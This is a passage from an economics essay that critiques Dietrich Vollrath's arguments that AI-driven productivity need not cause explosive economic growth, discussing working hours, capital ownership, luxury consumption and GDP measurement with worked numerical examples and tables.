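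He later applied this to farming, in a commentary on a 2023 debate in *Asterisk* magazine between Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu. Clancy's *Does Advanced AI Lead to 10x Faster Economic Growth?* describes the two sides. Clancy thinks growth of 20% a year or more is unlikely even with AI that can do all human mental work, and Besiroglu thinks it is likely. Vollrath imagined that AI made farming ten times as productive. The world already produces enough food for everyone, he wrote, so people might grow the same amount on a tenth of the land. Agricultural output would not grow, but the environment would benefit enormously.

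This could well happen in farming. But GWP includes everything people produce, and they could use the spare tractors and workers to make something else. In Vollrath's yoga example, people who needed less labour to grow lettuce put some of the labour they saved into yoga. GWP stays the same only if people leave the freed inputs idle across the whole economy.

### Shorter hours

Vollrath's main example is a 21-year-old worker in an economy where productivity grows by 30% a year. He assumes that only a third of this growth reaches wages, so her real wage grows by 10% a year. By 35 she earns nearly four times her starting wage, and Vollrath sees no reason why she could not retire. He suggests she could instead work 15 hours a week, or work every other year and travel in between.

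She could afford to retire at 35. If she lives on her starting wage, saves the rest and earns 10% a year on her savings, by then she has about 20 times her starting wage, and the return gives her twice that wage every year indefinitely. Whether she would want to retire is less clear, because people still working when she is 45 earn almost ten times her starting wage. Higher wages make people richer, which is a reason to take more time off, but they also mean giving up more pay for each hour off.

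Her early retirement also depends on owning a lot of capital. If millions of people followed her example, they would first have to build up large savings and would then supply less labour. This makes it harder to argue that labour and capital would shrink together.

The evidence on working hours supports Vollrath up to a point. *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) found that people work less in richer countries. In the 49 countries with the most comparable data, adults work an average of 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third, 21.7 in the middle third and 19 in the richest, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. These averages are lower than a normal working week because they include adults who have no job. *Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?*, by the same economists, used a model to compare two possible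 causes, higher taxes and a greater desire for leisure as incomes rise. It found that the desire for leisure mattered more, as Vollrath's argument requires.

But the difference in hours is small next to the difference in output. A fall from 28.5 hours to 19 cancels a 50% rise in output per hour, and the gap in output per hour between rich and poor countries is far larger than 50%. For illustration, if output per adult were ten times higher in the richest third of countries than in the poorest, output per hour would be 15 times higher, and each 30% rise in output per hour would correspond to a fall of about 4% in hours. If AI raised output per hour by 30% a year and people responded in the same way, output would grow by about 25% a year. This is below the threshold for explosive growth but about eight times the recent rate.

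Comparing countries at one time may also be a poor guide to how people would respond to a sudden boom. Within most countries, better-paid workers work fewer hours, but Bick and colleagues found that in the richest countries hours are flat or rise with the wage. The economist John Maynard Keynes suggested in 1930 that his generation's grandchildren might work 15 hours a week, once living standards had risen four- to eightfold. Growth of 2% a year since then amounts to a more than sixfold rise, yet full-time employees still work far more than 15 hours a week.

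Vollrath wrote that if productivity rose by 30% and inputs fell by 30%, GWP would not change. It would actually fall by 9%, since 1.3 × 0.7 = 0.91. To keep GWP constant, inputs would have to fall by about 23% (1/1.3 ≈ 0.77), and by another 23% each year that productivity kept growing by 30%.

That fall applies to labour and capital combined, and capital is hard to shed quickly. If 5% of it wears out each year, the stock shrinks by only 5% even when nobody invests, unless owners scrap or switch off machines that still work, so hours have to fall faster than the two combined. The table starts from a 40-hour week and gives capital a weight of one third in production, as before.

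| Years of 30% productivity growth | Weekly hours that keep output flat if capital also falls 23% a year | Weekly hours that keep output flat if capital falls 5% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 |
| 1 | 31 | 28 |
| 2 | 24 | 19 |
| 4 | 14 | 9 |
| 10 | 3 | 1 |

Once people settle on a shorter working week, output grows as fast as productivity again. Cutting the week from 40 hours to 15 would cancel less than four years of 30% annual growth, even if capital shrank in the same proportion.

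Vollrath's argument doesn't require falling inputs to cancel all the productivity growth, though. If productivity grew by 40% a year, inputs would have to fall by just over 7% a year to keep output growth below 30%, the threshold for explosive growth. At that rate, the working week would take about 13 years to shrink from 40 hours to 15, and output would meanwhile rise almost thirtyfold. Shorter hours could therefore keep growth just below the threshold for a while, but it would still be far faster than normal.

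### Choosing to own fewer machines

The argument about shorter hours assumes that production still needs people. Davidson argued in his emails with Vollrath that if AI automated much of production, people could work less without reducing the inputs to production. According to an economics paper quoted by Pethokoukis, the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but if AI could do all human work, "we would not be missed."

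Vollrath at first took Davidson to mean an economy that needed hardly any inputs, so that output depended on productivity alone. He accepted this in principle but thought it implausible within 50 to 100 years, because people would shed capital much more slowly than labour. Davidson explained that he meant robots replacing workers, with output proportional to capital. Vollrath replied that people might choose to hold less capital as productivity rose, asking, "How many robot servants can one family use?" He agreed with Davidson's summary that people might prefer less capital and slower growth even if they could have 30% growth without working.

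Economists often describe an owner's choice between consuming and reinvesting with a rule like this:

(1 + g)^θ = (1 + r) / (1 + ρ)

Here g is the growth rate of the owner's consumption, r is the annual return on capital, and ρ (rho) measures impatience. The exponent θ (theta) measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as the owner gets richer. In the earlier example of 30% growth from capital alone, each unit of capital produced 1.4 units of output a year and 5% of the capital wore out, so r is 135%. If ρ is 2%, owners choose growth below 30% only if θ is above about 3.2. Growth models often set θ between one and two. At two, owners would want their consumption to grow by about 52% a year.

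Vollrath's remark about servants implies that θ rises with wealth, until another robot is worth nothing to the family that owns it. That is plausible for servants, but the return on saving would be enormous, so owners would stop investing only once they were close to satisfied with everything, including things not yet invented.

Nearly all of them would also have to be satisfied. Suppose that the owners of 90% of the capital are satisfied and only replace what wears out, while the owners of the other 10% reinvest enough to grow their holdings by 30% a year. Total capital grows by only 3% in the first year. After about eight years the reinvestors own half of it and the total is growing by 15%, and after about 17 years they own 90% and it is growing by 27%. If they start with only a thousandth of the capital, they still own half within 27 years. Taxes or heirs who prefer spending could interrupt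 this growth, but it would not stop just because most people lost interest in owning more robots.

Concentrated ownership could also slow growth by leaving most people unable to buy much. In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas worked through models of this and concluded that output would probably not shrink, because the conditions required were too extreme. But he found that lost wages could weaken demand enough to push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Vollrath's argument is different, since he thinks people would have all they wanted.

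The owners might want the robots for medical research or military advantage rather than household use, and Vollrath accepted both as exceptions to his argument about demand. He said people might let robots that worked on health "produce themselves ad infinitum", which is hard to reconcile with a choice to hold less capital. A government that feared its neighbour would also have little reason to let its stock of robots shrink, even if its citizens were comfortable. Vollrath's answer therefore applies only to an economy that serves households with limited wants.

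### The Bezos example

Davidson also pointed out that some people already have incomes 10 to 1,000 times the US average. Raising everyone to those levels would multiply GWP by 60 to 6,000. At 30% growth a year, this would take 16 to 33 years, so demand does not seem to rule out a long period of explosive growth.

Vollrath answered with the example of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. He wrote that Bezos had roughly 60,000 times his own wealth but certainly not 60,000 times as many refrigerators. Most of Bezos's income goes into investments, which Vollrath said are not part of GDP. The things Bezos does buy are probably made inefficiently on purpose, like a bespoke suit whose yarn Peruvian villagers spin by hand.

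Vollrath is right that Bezos's investments don't count towards GDP if he is buying existing shares, but new warehouses, machines and rockets do count. Bezos is also an awkward example for Vollrath's view that the rich would choose to hold less capital, because he has far more than he could use up and, by Vollrath's own account, keeps adding to it.

To separate consumption from productivity, Vollrath imagined 99 ordinary people and Jeff Bezos. Each ordinary person consumes one unit of goods, which takes one unit of inputs to make. Bezos consumes 10,000 units, each of which takes two units of inputs to make. Vollrath then supposed that everyone started consuming as Bezos does.

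| | One Bezos | Everyone consumes like Bezos |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 10,099 | 1,000,000 |
| Inputs | 20,099 | 2,000,000 |
| Output per unit of input | 0.502 | 0.500 |

Productivity falls slightly, as Vollrath wanted to show, but output rises about 99-fold. Productivity barely changes because Bezos already consumes 99% of everything at the start. Vollrath noted that more ordinary people would make the difference larger. With a million people and one Bezos, if everyone consumed as much as Bezos, productivity would fall by roughly half, from 0.99 to 0.5, and output would rise about 9,900-fold.

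Even this fall depends on how Vollrath counts goods. He treats a hand-spun suit as one unit, the same as an ordinary suit. Statisticians value goods at their prices, so a luxury that takes twice the inputs, and therefore costs twice as much, counts as twice the output. Measured this way, output per unit of input doesn't change in his example.

The larger difficulty is finding 100 times the inputs. Human workers could not supply them, so if the suits have to be spun by hand, most people will never own one. Machines could supply them if people kept building more. Vollrath doubted that anyone would want to use two million units of inputs to give everybody a llama-hair suit. That is a reasonable objection to the waste, but it also implies that output could rise enormously if people wanted the suits. His stronger point is that inefficient luxuries are hard to produce more efficiently, because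 "You can't have a bespoke suit that is mass-produced." This limits how fast productivity can grow once people are rich, but it does not settle how much they produce before then.

### Free Diet Coke

In a 2014 blog post about Diet Coke, Vollrath makes a different case for separating GDP from technical progress. Low (2014) reprints a long passage from the post in *Why Innovation Does Not Equal GDP Growth*. Vollrath was responding to an opinion piece in which the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that people were too gloomy about growth. According to Northwestern University's *Gloomy Economic Stats Don't Tell the Full Story* (2014), Mokyr thought GDP suited "a steel-and-wheat economy" better than one based on information.

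Vollrath agreed with Mokyr that the scope for innovation was still practically infinite. He argued that GDP might miss much of it, because GDP measures what people produce in a given period. If nearly all the work goes into designing a product and copies are free, the product adds to GDP only in the year someone develops it. In one version of his example, Coca-Cola can no longer charge for cans of Diet Coke but still owns the recipe and rents it out. He thought many current innovations were like this, and that GDP would fall even though people were better off.

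Suppose Coca-Cola sells 100 cans at $1 each, of which 80 cents pays for making the can and 20 cents for the recipe. If the cans become free to make and the company charges only for the recipe, its revenue falls from $100 to $20. Measured at the old price, though, the same 100 cans still count as $100 of output, or more if people drink more. Customers also have $80 left to spend on something else, and the workers and lorries that used to make and deliver the cans are available to produce it. Total GDP therefore need not fall even in current prices, unless people choose to leave those workers and lorries idle.

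Hulten and Nakamura (2017) developed a more formal version of the idea. Ordinary productivity growth lets firms produce the same output with fewer inputs. Their model adds innovations that save output, which let consumers get more benefit from each dollar they spend on goods. In the model, living standards can therefore rise faster than inflation-adjusted GDP. If AI brought many such innovations, people's lives could improve much faster than GWP grew, even if they worked and invested as much as before.
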